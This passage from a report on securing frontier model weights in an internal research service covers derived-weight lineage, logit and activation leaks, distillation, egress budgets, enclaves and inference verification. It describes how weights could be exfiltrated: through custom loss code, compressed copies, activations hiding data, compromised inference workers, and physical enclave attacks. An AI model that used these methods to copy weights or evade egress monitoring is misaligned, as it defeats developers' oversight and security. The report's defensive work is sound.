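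Horwitz and colleagues studied only LoRA, on models far smaller than a frontier model, and thought recovering the base weights after full fine-tuning was probably the hardest case. They knew of no defence and expected later methods to need fewer models. A developer therefore can't assume that a few merged checkpoints are safe just because the 2024 method needed more. It is simpler to protect each checkpoint like the base model, even if the tuned model refuses requests that the base would answer.

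### What commercial services let customers take away

Tinker lets users download the adapters they train. This gives away little, because anyone can download the base models from Hugging Face. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights*, an older page, describes downloading the same file the service uses for sampling. The current download function accepts only checkpoints the user saved for export, which makes it easier to leave exports out of an internal version.

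Services built on secret models seem to keep the tuned weights. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* documents commands for granting and deleting permissions on a fine-tuned checkpoint, so customers can share a model without transferring the file. Microsoft has scheduled deployments of one fine-tuned version of GPT-4o on its Foundry platform to end on 31 March 2027. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can find the finished model in the platform's list of tuned models. These details show where customers use the models, but they are only indirect evidence of a ban on exports. Customers who need certainty can check their contracts.

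Amazon Web Services states that it manages and stores the custom models that customers make in Bedrock, its service for hosted models. A customer may supply the encryption key and can later make the model unusable by withdrawing Bedrock's access to that key, without ever having held the weights.

Amazon's Nova models are the closest example for a developer that wants to offer full fine-tuning of secret weights. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*, customers can train these models with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and the service keeps the checkpoints in storage it manages. Customers can use them there for evaluations or for inference in Bedrock. AWS's *CreateCustomModel* explains that a customer can move a model from training to inference by giving Bedrock its storage address.

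An internal broker can likewise offer Tinker's commands for resuming training and sampling, leave out the one for downloading, and give researchers a reference to each saved model. Most researchers would lose little. One who studies the structure of adapters would still need the weights themselves, but the broker could run her analysis, or the security team could approve the export of that adapter.

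### How custom training code can expose the weights

Storage rules don't help if a researcher's own code runs in the process that holds the weights. Suppose a developer lets researchers upload loss functions as Python code and runs them inside the training worker to save time. The worker gives each function only the log-probabilities of some tokens. But PyTorch attaches a record of how it calculated those numbers, which it needs to compute gradients, and the record includes references to weight matrices. A function can follow those references and copy the weights to the run's output folder or return them as a "metric".

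The researcher would then have raw weight access, even though her job credential still can't open the checkpoint store. Large output files might not arouse suspicion. Redwood Research points out that machine-learning research often produces very large files, and that a thief could split the weights into fragments and take them one at a time. Custom optimisers, custom data loaders and code that comes with a model create the same risk. Thinking Machines' merging tool has an option, off by default, to run the code that comes with a model, which some architectures require.

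The safest remedy is to accept only fixed operations. For Nova, customers submit a recipe, a configuration file that tells the service how to run the job. AWS also requires an isolated group of machines for Nova training on HyperPod. A broker that accepts recipes can check each value against a list of permitted settings, and it doesn't have to run any of the researcher's code beside the weights. But researchers can then use only methods that the engineers have already built.

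A separate process allows more freedom but is slower. Tinker's custom loss functions already work this way, since they run on the researcher's own machine, and Fireworks AI uses the same method. Separation doesn't protect the weights if the second process runs under the worker's credential, because that process can then load the checkpoint. Shared memory or a shared disk could also expose the weights.

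A new optimiser for adapters could also run in a separate process inside the protected environment, because it needs the adapter and its gradients but not the base model. In the trillion-parameter example, the worker would have to send the optimiser about 31 GB of gradients at every step. That might be acceptable between neighbouring machines but not over an ordinary office network.

Full fine-tuning requires the optimiser to update every weight, so separating the optimiser from the worker achieves nothing. The developer must then review the code and use a hash to check that the worker runs exactly the version the reviewers approved. Because review is slow and a reviewer can miss a few lines that copy data into an innocent-looking log, it is best kept for projects that can use neither fixed operations nor a separate process.

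### A rule for derived weights

A developer can give each of these files the same protection as the most protected weights that went into it. This rule also covers later generations. If someone trains a new adapter on a merged checkpoint, the adapter gets the same protection as that checkpoint, and therefore as the original base.

The security team should raise the weights' security level if fine-tuning has made the model more dangerous, for example by training it to find software vulnerabilities. It should lower the level only through a recorded decision. Adapters also start at the base model's level, but the team can approve their export more readily because they can't run without the base model. Before approving an export, the team should check who will receive the adapter and whether they have access to the base model's weights.

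The rule only works if the developer knows where each file came from. Whenever the broker saves derived weights, it should write a lineage record with:

- a hash of the file, and whether it is an adapter, a merged checkpoint, a full model or optimiser state
- hashes of the base model and any other weights that went into it
- the job, training data and code version that produced it
- its protection level and the location of every copy
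- the name of its owner
- its expiry date

Tinker lets users attach their own notes to a checkpoint, such as the training step. An internal broker should record the checkpoint's parents itself, because it attaches the adapter to the base model and can log which base it used. A researcher might enter the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose.

Sometimes an investigator will find a file without a record. Work by Horwitz and colleagues suggests a way to check which base model it came from. If two merged models share a base, subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between their low-rank corrections. They used this to pick out a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a group based on version 1.5. A developer can similarly subtract a suspected base from the unknown file, matrix by matrix. If every difference has a low rank, apart from rounding, the file is almost certainly a merged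 checkpoint from that base. The check is less useful after full fine-tuning, which can change a matrix in every direction.

The owner must justify keeping the file. On Tinker, only the owner of a training run can publish its checkpoints to other users. A broker can likewise let only the owner share the files inside the company, and can pass them to the owner's manager if the owner leaves.

Tinker keeps checkpoints until someone deletes them, unless the user sets an expiry time. A broker for secret weights should set an expiry time by default and require the owner to renew it. If the broker also encrypts each file with a separate key, it can destroy that key on the expiry date, which makes forgotten backups unreadable too, but not copies that someone has already decrypted.

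### One base model, twenty adapters and two merged checkpoints

Suppose 20 projects each train an adapter on the same trillion-parameter model. One researcher merges adapter 3 for a two-week test of inference speed. The product team merges adapter 8 because it plans to release that version.

| Files | Total size | Protection | Owner | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 TB | Only the broker's workers and 20 approved people can read it | Head of the model's release | When the developer retires the model |
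| 20 adapters | 310 GB | Same store as the base, with export by approval | The researcher who trained each one | 90 days, renewable |
| Merged checkpoint 3 | 2 TB | Same as the base | The researcher running the speed test | 14 days |
| Merged checkpoint 8 | 2 TB | Same as the base | Head of the product team | When the product ends |

Without the rule, the researcher might save merged checkpoint 3 in her team's shared folder under the name "speed test". If 30 colleagues who can't read the base can open that folder, the number of people who can take a complete model rises from 20 to 50. If each person has a 98% chance of not leaking it, which is Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance that nobody leaks it falls from 67% to 36%.

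Under the rule, the merged file stays in the protected store, and the speed test runs there. The broker deletes the file after 14 days. The researcher loses nothing, because the broker can rebuild it from the base and adapter 3 if she needs it again. After 90 days, the owners renew six adapters, including adapter 8, and the broker deletes the other 14. That frees about 220 GB and prevents colleagues from using outdated versions by mistake, but it does little to protect against theft.

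A year later, the developer retires the base model and wants to make sure nobody can run it. The lineage records list seven remaining descendants: six adapters and merged checkpoint 8. Deleting the base makes the adapters useless on their own, but merged checkpoint 8 still runs. Anyone who can read both merged checkpoint 8 and adapter 8 can also restore the base by subtracting the adapter from the checkpoint. If the product still needs the merged checkpoint, the developer should delete adapter 8 and keep protecting the merged file as it protected the base.

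## Limiting what the services' outputs reveal about the weights

The model computes its text, probabilities and activations from the weights, so these outputs can reveal information about the weights even if a broker keeps every weight file in its store. What a person could learn depends on the kind of output and how much of it they collect, so a developer needs to limit both.

### What each kind of output discloses

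The table lists the outputs from least to most revealing. The sizes are for one million tokens from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width (the number of values each layer produces per token) of 16,384.

| Output | Size | What it reveals | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 MB | The model's behaviour, but almost nothing about particular weights | A token quota |
| Probabilities of the top five tokens | 30 MB | How confident the model is, and much more if users can choose which tokens appear | No adjusting of token scores in the same request |
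| Logits for every token | 200 GB | The model's width and part of its last layer | Use them beside the model and return only the result |
| Activations | 33 GB per layer | Examples of what each layer does to its input | An export budget |
| Gradients | 33 GB per layer | How each layer responds to small changes, sometimes including rows of a weight matrix | Return a fixed score instead |

There is little direct evidence about how much gradients reveal about a language model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 result that an attacker who can compute gradients can copy a two-layer network almost bit for bit, but such a network is far simpler than a language model. Gradients still belong at the bottom of the table because some of them are rows of a weight matrix.

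Full logits take up six times as much space as one layer's activations but reveal less, because 100,000 logits contain only 16,384 independent numbers.

### Why full logits reveal the last layer

A model computes its logits with one final multiplication. The last layer produces a list h of d numbers, where d is the width, and a matrix W turns them into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

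z = Wh.

W has V rows and d columns. Since V is usually much larger than d, the logits can't vary independently.

Take a toy model with three tokens and a width of one, where W is the column (2, 1, −1). If h is 2, the logits are (4, 2, −2), and if h is −3, they are (−6, −3, 3). Every reply is a multiple of (2, 1, −1), so someone who compares a few replies can see that the width is one and that the entries of W are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1. They can't tell whether W is (2, 1, −1) or (4, 2, −2), because halving h in the second case would produce the same logits.

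In a full-size model with a width of 16,384, the first 16,384 replies to varied prompts will also normally be independent of each other, and every later reply is a weighted sum of those. The number of independent replies, called the rank, therefore stops rising at the model's width. The replies also reveal W up to an unknown d by d matrix, which corresponds to the unknown scale in the toy model. In the example model, W has 1.6 billion entries, or 0.16% of a trillion parameters.

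Returning probabilities for every token instead of logits doesn't help. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the probabilities have the same restriction as the logits.

### The 2024 attacks on production models, and later work

Two groups used this structure on commercial models in early 2024. No provider they knew of returned all the logits, but OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. By pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five, the researchers could recover all the logits over many requests.

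Carlini and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They recovered the last matrix of ada for about $4 and of babbage for about $12, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. They did not extract the last matrices of these two models, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths.

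Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 replies from gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated the cost at under $1,000. Their measurements suggested that the model's width was at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty replies would make the estimate too high.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Every remedy has a drawback for users. Hiding the probabilities but keeping the bias only makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias stops the attack, but customers use the bias to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested a list of forbidden tokens as a partial substitute. They also considered adding noise to the logits, which could make the model less useful. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might choose to leave the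 leak open, since customers can use it to detect an unannounced change of model.

An internal broker can be stricter with little loss to research. It can return only the top five probabilities, let researchers specify forbidden tokens, and run analyses that need all the logits on their behalf. The training service needs a separate rule because it returns the log-probability of any token a researcher includes in an example, so she could score every possible next word by submitting them one at a time. Capping the number of continuations a project can score for the same prompt would prevent this, and few experiments need thousands.

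A limit on bytes alone would not be enough, because someone can find the example model's width from about 540 MB of logits, and all of W takes up only 3.3 GB. However, Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. This leak matters more when outsiders use the service, since many of a developer's own researchers already know the width.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer. Later work has been mostly theoretical. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the low-rank argument from single tokens to sequences and gives an algorithm for learning from logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) shows how logit queries could produce a model with similar outputs, but not recover the original weights. *Provably Learning Attention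 with Queries* (2026) addresses recovering weights from outputs, but in a simplified setting that, according to the paper, has no immediate implications.

### Whether stored activations could reveal the weights

A commenter on Shlegeris's post about Tinker raised a different concern, that someone might be able to extract the weights from the residual stream if researchers can save it in bulk. The commenter thought this would be very laborious.

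Someone who sees the activations before and after a layer could in principle work out its weights, because each pair of activations shows what the layer does to an input. If the layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, anyone with as many linearly independent inputs, and their outputs, as the matrix has columns could solve for every entry.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for simple networks. In a fully connected network with certain smooth activation functions, an observer who sees every layer almost always needs only one more input than the number of values in the widest layer. An observer who sees only the final output needs about two inputs per weight, according to the paper's general bound. For 100 layers of width 16,384, that is 16,385 inputs instead of 54 billion. The paper proves a similar reduction for stacks of attention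 layers.

These results don't show that anyone can reconstruct a language model. The attention proof leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation, and Sarangi and colleagues leave language models to future work. If the broker allows reads only between whole layers, an attacker would also have to work out the attention and feed-forward matrices together, which is much harder than solving linear equations.

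The small number of inputs is also misleading, because each one produces so much data. In the fully connected example, 16,385 inputs produce about 27 billion activations, as many as the network has weights. Reconstruction can't get around a limit on outgoing data, since nobody can learn more bits about the weights than they take out. But a developer might approve terabytes of activations as harmless research data without counting them towards that limit.

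Some activations need a stricter rule. In most models, the input to the first layer is a row of the embedding matrix, which stores a list of numbers for each token. A researcher who reads this input for all 100,000 tokens has copied the whole matrix, so the broker shouldn't offer that read point. A project that gets both the last layer's output and the full logits can also solve for W exactly, because it knows h. For other layers, exporting a few that are far apart is safer than exporting many consecutive ones.

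### Copying weights and distilling a model

In distillation, someone collects a model's outputs and trains another model to imitate them. The new model may be weaker than a direct copy of the original, but making it requires no access to the weights, only the kind of output that the broker exists to provide.

Distillation also needs far less data transfer than copying the weights. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 GB, or 0.2% of a 2 TB checkpoint. A connection that would take 23 days to copy the checkpoint could send the answers in 67 minutes.

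Even a few bits can carry useful information. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku, ask the stronger Claude Opus ten yes/no questions about its attempt at a problem and then try again. Among problems that only the stronger models had solved, Haiku then got 23% to 72% right on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, Opus had the correct answer when it replied, and on the easier benchmarks much of the gain remained when Haiku answered its own questions. The experiment also only helped Haiku with individual problems and did not train it. Still, it suggests that no practical limit on bytes will stop a model's knowledge from getting out.

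A broker is therefore far better at preventing copying than at preventing distillation. It can make distillation harder by setting token quotas, withholding full probabilities (which make good training material) and flagging projects that collect answers on an unusually wide range of subjects. Some researchers will have good reasons to distil, such as making a cheaper model. They should register the new model and list the model it was distilled from. The rule for derived weights won't automatically apply to the new model, because it wasn't made from the original weights.

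### Egress limits

Limiting how fast data can leave a system makes the weights harder to copy because they are so large. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict how fast data can leave the environments where Anthropic stores its weights. Anthropic called the controls experimental and did not give a rate. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

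The time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the permitted rate. At 1 MB per second, 2 TB takes 2 million seconds, or 23 days. But a thief may be able to compress the weights and copy less than 2 TB. RAND advised developers to assume that weights can be compressed to a tenth of their size in memory, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16 with little loss.

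| Data the thief needs | At 1 MB per second | At 0.1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, the full checkpoint | 23 days | 231 days |
| 200 GB, a tenth | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 125 GB, a sixteenth | 35 hours | 14 days |

Whether these times are long enough depends on how quickly the security team would notice a leak. If the team has a 10% chance each day of detecting a steady leak, a thief has a 9% chance of going undetected for 23 days but an 86% chance of going undetected for 35 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks and give a response team time to act, and leaks so slow that the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. In one of the paper's examples, 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which together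 could make up the whole model. The limit must therefore apply to all outgoing traffic combined, including logs and backups, and not only to each server.

Better compression of text would allow a lower limit. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 MB per second carries 250,000 tokens per second. In their 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues used a language model with adapters for different topics to compress chat text to about a tenth of its size as tokens, or less than 2 bits per token. Compressed this way, the same traffic would need roughly 60 KB per second, and sending out 2 TB at that rate would take about a year. But the sender and receiver must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and small rounding differences between machines can make the text unreadable.

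Compression like this does not help interpretability projects. At 1 MB per second, exporting the 3.3 TB of activations that a million tokens produce across 100 layers would take 38 days, and exporting Goodfire's 33 TB would take more than a year. A limit high enough to make such exports practical would no longer protect the checkpoint.

The developer can avoid this conflict by applying the strict limit where data leaves the protected environment. Inside that environment, activations can move quickly from the model's workers to analysis machines that have no permission to read checkpoints. The analysis machines need the same isolation as the workers, because someone who took over a worker could send them weights disguised as activations.

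### Export budgets and what they cost researchers

The developer can divide the total limit into a daily budget for each project. In the invented portfolio, a broker with activation access serves 80 projects. If the 65 that need only text, probabilities or fine-tuning get 100 MB a day each, and the 15 activation projects get 1 GB each, the total is 21.5 GB a day, or an average of 0.25 MB per second. A thief who controlled one activation project would need 200 days to take a version of the weights a tenth of the full size, but one who controlled all 80 projects would need only nine, so the security team should also monitor the total. Only people should be able to create projects, because an agent that could create its own could give itself any number of budgets.

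Output budgets restrict large evaluations the most. The evaluator who wanted to run 720 hacking attempts in five days would produce up to 1.2 GB of text a day, 12 times her allowance. She could analyse the transcripts inside the environment and export only the scores, or ask for a temporary increase.

Reducing the precision of exported activations makes each export smaller and makes it harder to solve for the weights, though the errors may average out over many examples. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size, and using 4 bits reduces 33 GB to 8 GB. Researchers who study weak signals lose the most, because rounding can erase those signals. Experiments that change activations can continue at full precision, since the values never leave the broker. For token probabilities, the broker should round the logarithm, because rounding the probability itself to three decimal places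 would turn a one-in-a-million chance into zero.

Computing summaries beside the model, such as one probe score per token, reduces the output much more. But the researcher has to know in advance what to calculate, which makes exploratory work and debugging harder. She can do some of that work on the analysis machines if they have the tools she needs. The broker also has to check what counts as a summary, because the average of a single activation is the activation itself. It can require each average to cover a minimum number of tokens and still count every result against the project's budget.

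Some projects will need a large export anyway, for example to share a dataset with an outside laboratory. A second person should check which layers and how many tokens it contains, who will receive it, and what the same project has exported before. A separate worker can recompute a random sample to confirm that the file contains activations. If someone had replaced 1% of the file with weights, a sample of 500 tokens would have a 99% chance of including a replaced entry.

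This check can miss data hidden in the last bits of each number, where legitimate runs also differ slightly because of rounding. If the check has to ignore two of every 16 bits, a 3.3 TB file could hide about 410 GB, more than enough for a compressed copy of the weights. Rounding each number to 8 bits before export removes most of that space.

Reviewing exports slows down researchers who need a new dataset every few days, and it discourages them from sharing data that others could use to check their results. The developer can reduce the delay by approving a type of export once, with fixed layers, precision and size, and then reviewing only requests that differ from it.

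## Enclaves and proof of which weights answered

Budgets and export rules limit what researchers can get out of a broker, but they do little to constrain the people who run it. An administrator can copy the memory of a running worker, attach a debugger to it or replace its software. If the developer rents its machines, some of the cloud company's staff can do the same, because they control the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones. Anyone who can open the server can also attack the hardware.

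An enclave prevents most of these people from reading the weights. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no software can read, turns off debugging, and signs a statement identifying the software that is running (attestation). An administrator can still switch the machine off, but can't read a copy of the enclave's memory. The developer still has to trust the company that made the processor, the program inside the enclave, and whoever decides which programs may have the key that decrypts the weights.

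### From start-up to an encrypted reply

Suppose the broker's worker runs in an enclave and its weights are stored encrypted on an ordinary disk. In the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a request then involves five steps:

1. The machine measures its software as it starts. Each layer, from the firmware up to the worker program, computes a hash of the next one before starting it.
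2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that contains the hashes and the public key.
3. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the hashes match an approved version. It then encrypts the weights' decryption key with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can use it.
4. The enclave fetches the encrypted checkpoint and decrypts it in protected memory.
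5. The researcher's computer also checks the report, then encrypts her question for the enclave. The enclave runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

With ordinary disk encryption, the key server checks only who is requesting the key. With an enclave, it also checks the hash of the software that will receive the key. If an administrator adds a line that writes the weights to a file, the hash changes and the server doesn't release the key.

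A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the software, but not that the software is safe. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses reproducible builds. Anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file and hash, so reviewers can be sure that the code they read is the code that runs. The program must also stay the same after start-up. An enclave with a remote login service could pass the check, and an administrator could then log in and change the code. Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

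### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how the company was adapting its joint design with Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) to its own servers. Most of the inference server stays outside the protected part, because engineers change it often. A small program called a loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts data, passes it to the GPU or other accelerator, and returns encrypted results. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and the system signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. As long as the loader runs correctly, the weights stay confidential whatever the rest of the server does.

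A research broker could be divided in the same way. Quotas and scheduling could stay outside the trusted program, and each approved interpretability operation could be a signed program. Anthropic was also considering whether the loader should limit outgoing data or require a safety classifier's signature before running the model. A developer could also have the loader withhold each answer until the log server confirms it has recorded the request, so that an administrator couldn't get unrecorded answers by switching off the log. However, the joint paper covers only inference and leaves out training and interpretability, which need code that changes more often. This makes it harder to keep the trusted program small.

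The protection also has to cover the GPUs. Nvidia's H100 supports this directly, since it can decrypt data inside the GPU and attest to its own state. The developer can attach an accelerator without such support to the processor's enclave, but the data then crosses between the two chips unencrypted. In June 2025, Anthropic said that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and that it would rely on its cloud providers for physical and hypervisor security in the meantime. The joint paper doesn't address the connections between accelerators, which matter a great deal for a 2 TB model spread over at least 25 GPUs.

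Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key server's rules can get around all of this by approving a program of their own and decrypting the weights. If the key server belongs to the cloud company, a thief may need only one stolen administrator account. Running the key server inside the enclave avoids this, and RAND in effect requires it for SL4 and SL5, but such a system is harder to build. The developer should require two people to approve each change to the rules. It should also withdraw approval from old versions of the worker, because otherwise an attacker could start one with a known flaw and the key server would send it the key.

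### What enclaves cost

Enclaves add little overhead to ordinary inference. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports just under 1% more latency for Qwen-32B with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, measured on an unaudited prototype. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, puts the overhead of Nvidia's confidential computing at about 5% to 7% in production.

Interpretability work has a higher overhead than plain inference. Tinfoil reports a test in which the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs with hooks from vllm-lens. The overhead was 33% to 38%. Tinfoil attributes most of this to the interpretability tool and to how the model has to run for it, so much of the overhead would probably remain without an enclave. If these percentages translate directly into GPU time, work that now needs 100 GPUs would need 105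 to 107 for plain inference and 133 to 138 for interpretability.

### Physical attacks on enclave hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat its enclaves. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report on TEE.fail, the latest of three such attacks. The attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel and place a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the motherboard. The two earlier attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also works on the newest Intel and AMD enclaves. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on those enclaves, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack breaks GPU attestation too. If attestation is broken, a key server might send the decryption key to an attacker's machine.

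Intel and AMD published advisories in response but said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model. RAND's criteria for SL4 and SL5 call for enclaves that resist physical attack, so a developer aiming for those levels has to provide that protection itself, for example with guards and locked, tamper-evident racks. An enclave is still very useful against a remote attacker or an administrator who never enters the building. It offers much less protection against the data centre's owner, whose staff may be able to get the physical access and software control that TEE.fail requires.

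### Evaluations in which both sides keep a secret

An outside evaluator who sends test questions through an API reveals them to the developer. If the questions end up in training data, even by accident, the next model may score well because it has seen them before. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models tested. The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model herself, but few developers would give her the weights.

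An enclave lets an evaluator test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. Both sides check the attestation report, then the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions to the same enclave, which returns only the results they agreed on. Both must also approve the code, but the developer's inference code may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's grading code may reveal the test. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

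*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of this approach by Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such collaborations. The three organisations used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Most of the time went on writing and approving the evaluation, so faster hardware would have saved little time.

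In two trials in 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on Google Cloud. AVERI used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the trials as a way to prevent contamination and protect sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity.

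These accounts come from the participants, but they are good evidence that organisations can agree on such a test and complete it with assets they care about. It is harder to assess how well the evaluators' prompts were protected, because Google owned both the model and the data centre. Trask and colleagues argue that the secrets are safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but the physical attacks of 2025 suggest that a provider might not need the manufacturer's help. There is no sign that Google tried such an attack, but an evaluator with very sensitive questions could ask to use a cloud that neither side owns.

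Evaluators who need a model's internals will have to wait longer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard interface that returns measurements of the model's internals but no weights. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface. Pour Demain's experiment with GLM-5.1 is a step toward such an interface.

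In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, considers where enclaves fit among other safeguards. The paper rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. It rates the risk of model theft as high for reading a model's internals and medium for sending it queries, since an evaluator could distil the model from its answers. Overall, it describes permission to change the model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access.

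Hurel and colleagues list enclaves, confidential inference, session logs, staff screening and contracts among the developer's defences against theft. Stolen credentials and access that outlasts a project make every other risk worse, and an enclave does little about either, because anyone with a valid login can still use the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. Their ratings, which they call indicative, are based on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, including three workshops. Google supported their project.

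### Checking which weights produced an answer

Inference verification shows whether an output came from a specific set of weights, but not who else has a copy of them. A thief running an exact copy would pass the check, and a developer could fail it by serving the wrong checkpoint even if it had kept its weights secret.

An outside evaluator can use verification to confirm that she tested the model the developer named. The developer can use it internally to detect a checkpoint swapped for a fine-tuned version, an inference worker running in a lower-precision number format, or a compromised worker hiding pieces of the weights in its answers.

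Attestation is one way to verify which weights produced an answer. The enclave hashes the weights as it loads them, includes the hash in its report and signs each answer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses enclaves to link a model to its test results. The enclave runs the benchmark and publishes a signed result in a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using passed. This approach depends on the hardware, so it is also vulnerable to physical attacks.

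A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data it used, avoids that weakness. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, which rules them out for a busy broker.

Recomputing a sample of the answers is much cheaper. The service records each question, the answer, the settings and the seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). A separate machine with a trusted copy of the weights then checks whether those weights would have produced the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the machine already has all the tokens and can process them together. Even a small sample is useful. If a worker uses the wrong weights for 500 answers and the developer checks a random 1% of all answers, it has a 99%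 chance of checking at least one of those 500.

Rounding can make two machines running the same weights produce different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, so the check has to allow some disagreement. At each position, the checking machine should continue from the token in the recorded answer, not its own, so that one mismatch doesn't cause others.

Suppose, using invented rates, that machines running the right model disagree on 1% of tokens, and that a model with altered weights disagrees on 5%. In a 1,000-token answer, the developer would expect about 10 mismatches from the right model and 50 from the altered one. If the developer flags answers with 25 or more mismatches, it will wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers from the right model and miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 from the altered one, provided mismatches are independent. Small changes to the model are much harder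 to detect. If the altered weights disagree on only 1.2% of tokens, the developer needs about 150,000 tokens to be equally sure, so it has to combine many answers.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on weight exfiltration, measured how much variation uncompromised machines produce, because an attacker can hide data only in differences that the check accepts as normal. A tighter limit on those differences makes it take longer to smuggle out the weights. Reproducible arithmetic would allow a tighter limit, though it might slow the service down.

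Anthropic reported progress on inference verification in the 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its prototype works on live production traffic and tests whether the expected weights produced the answers. Anthropic used to call the project "provable inference", but changed the name because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance. The update doesn't explain the method or give an error rate or cost, so outsiders can't yet judge how small a change the prototype would detect.

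While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic. A signature lets the recipient detect any change made to the tokens after signing. It doesn't show which weights produced them, because a server with the wrong checkpoint can sign its answers just as well. Anthropic said signing had already caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This suggests the system can detect rare faults in real traffic, but an attacker who controlled the signing server would be much harder to catch.

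An outside evaluator can't recompute answers without the weights, so she would have to trust the developer's machine to check them. The developer could run the checker in an enclave and let her inspect its code and attestation report. The checker needs to process only a sample of the answers, so the developer could do this even if most of its inference servers don't support enclaves.

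## Research that still needs the weights

Some experiments require reading or changing the weights in ways no service yet offers. In the invented portfolio, seven of the 100 projects still had raw access to the strongest model after the broker gained activation access. Two needed gradients, two read the weights, and three changed the code that runs the model.

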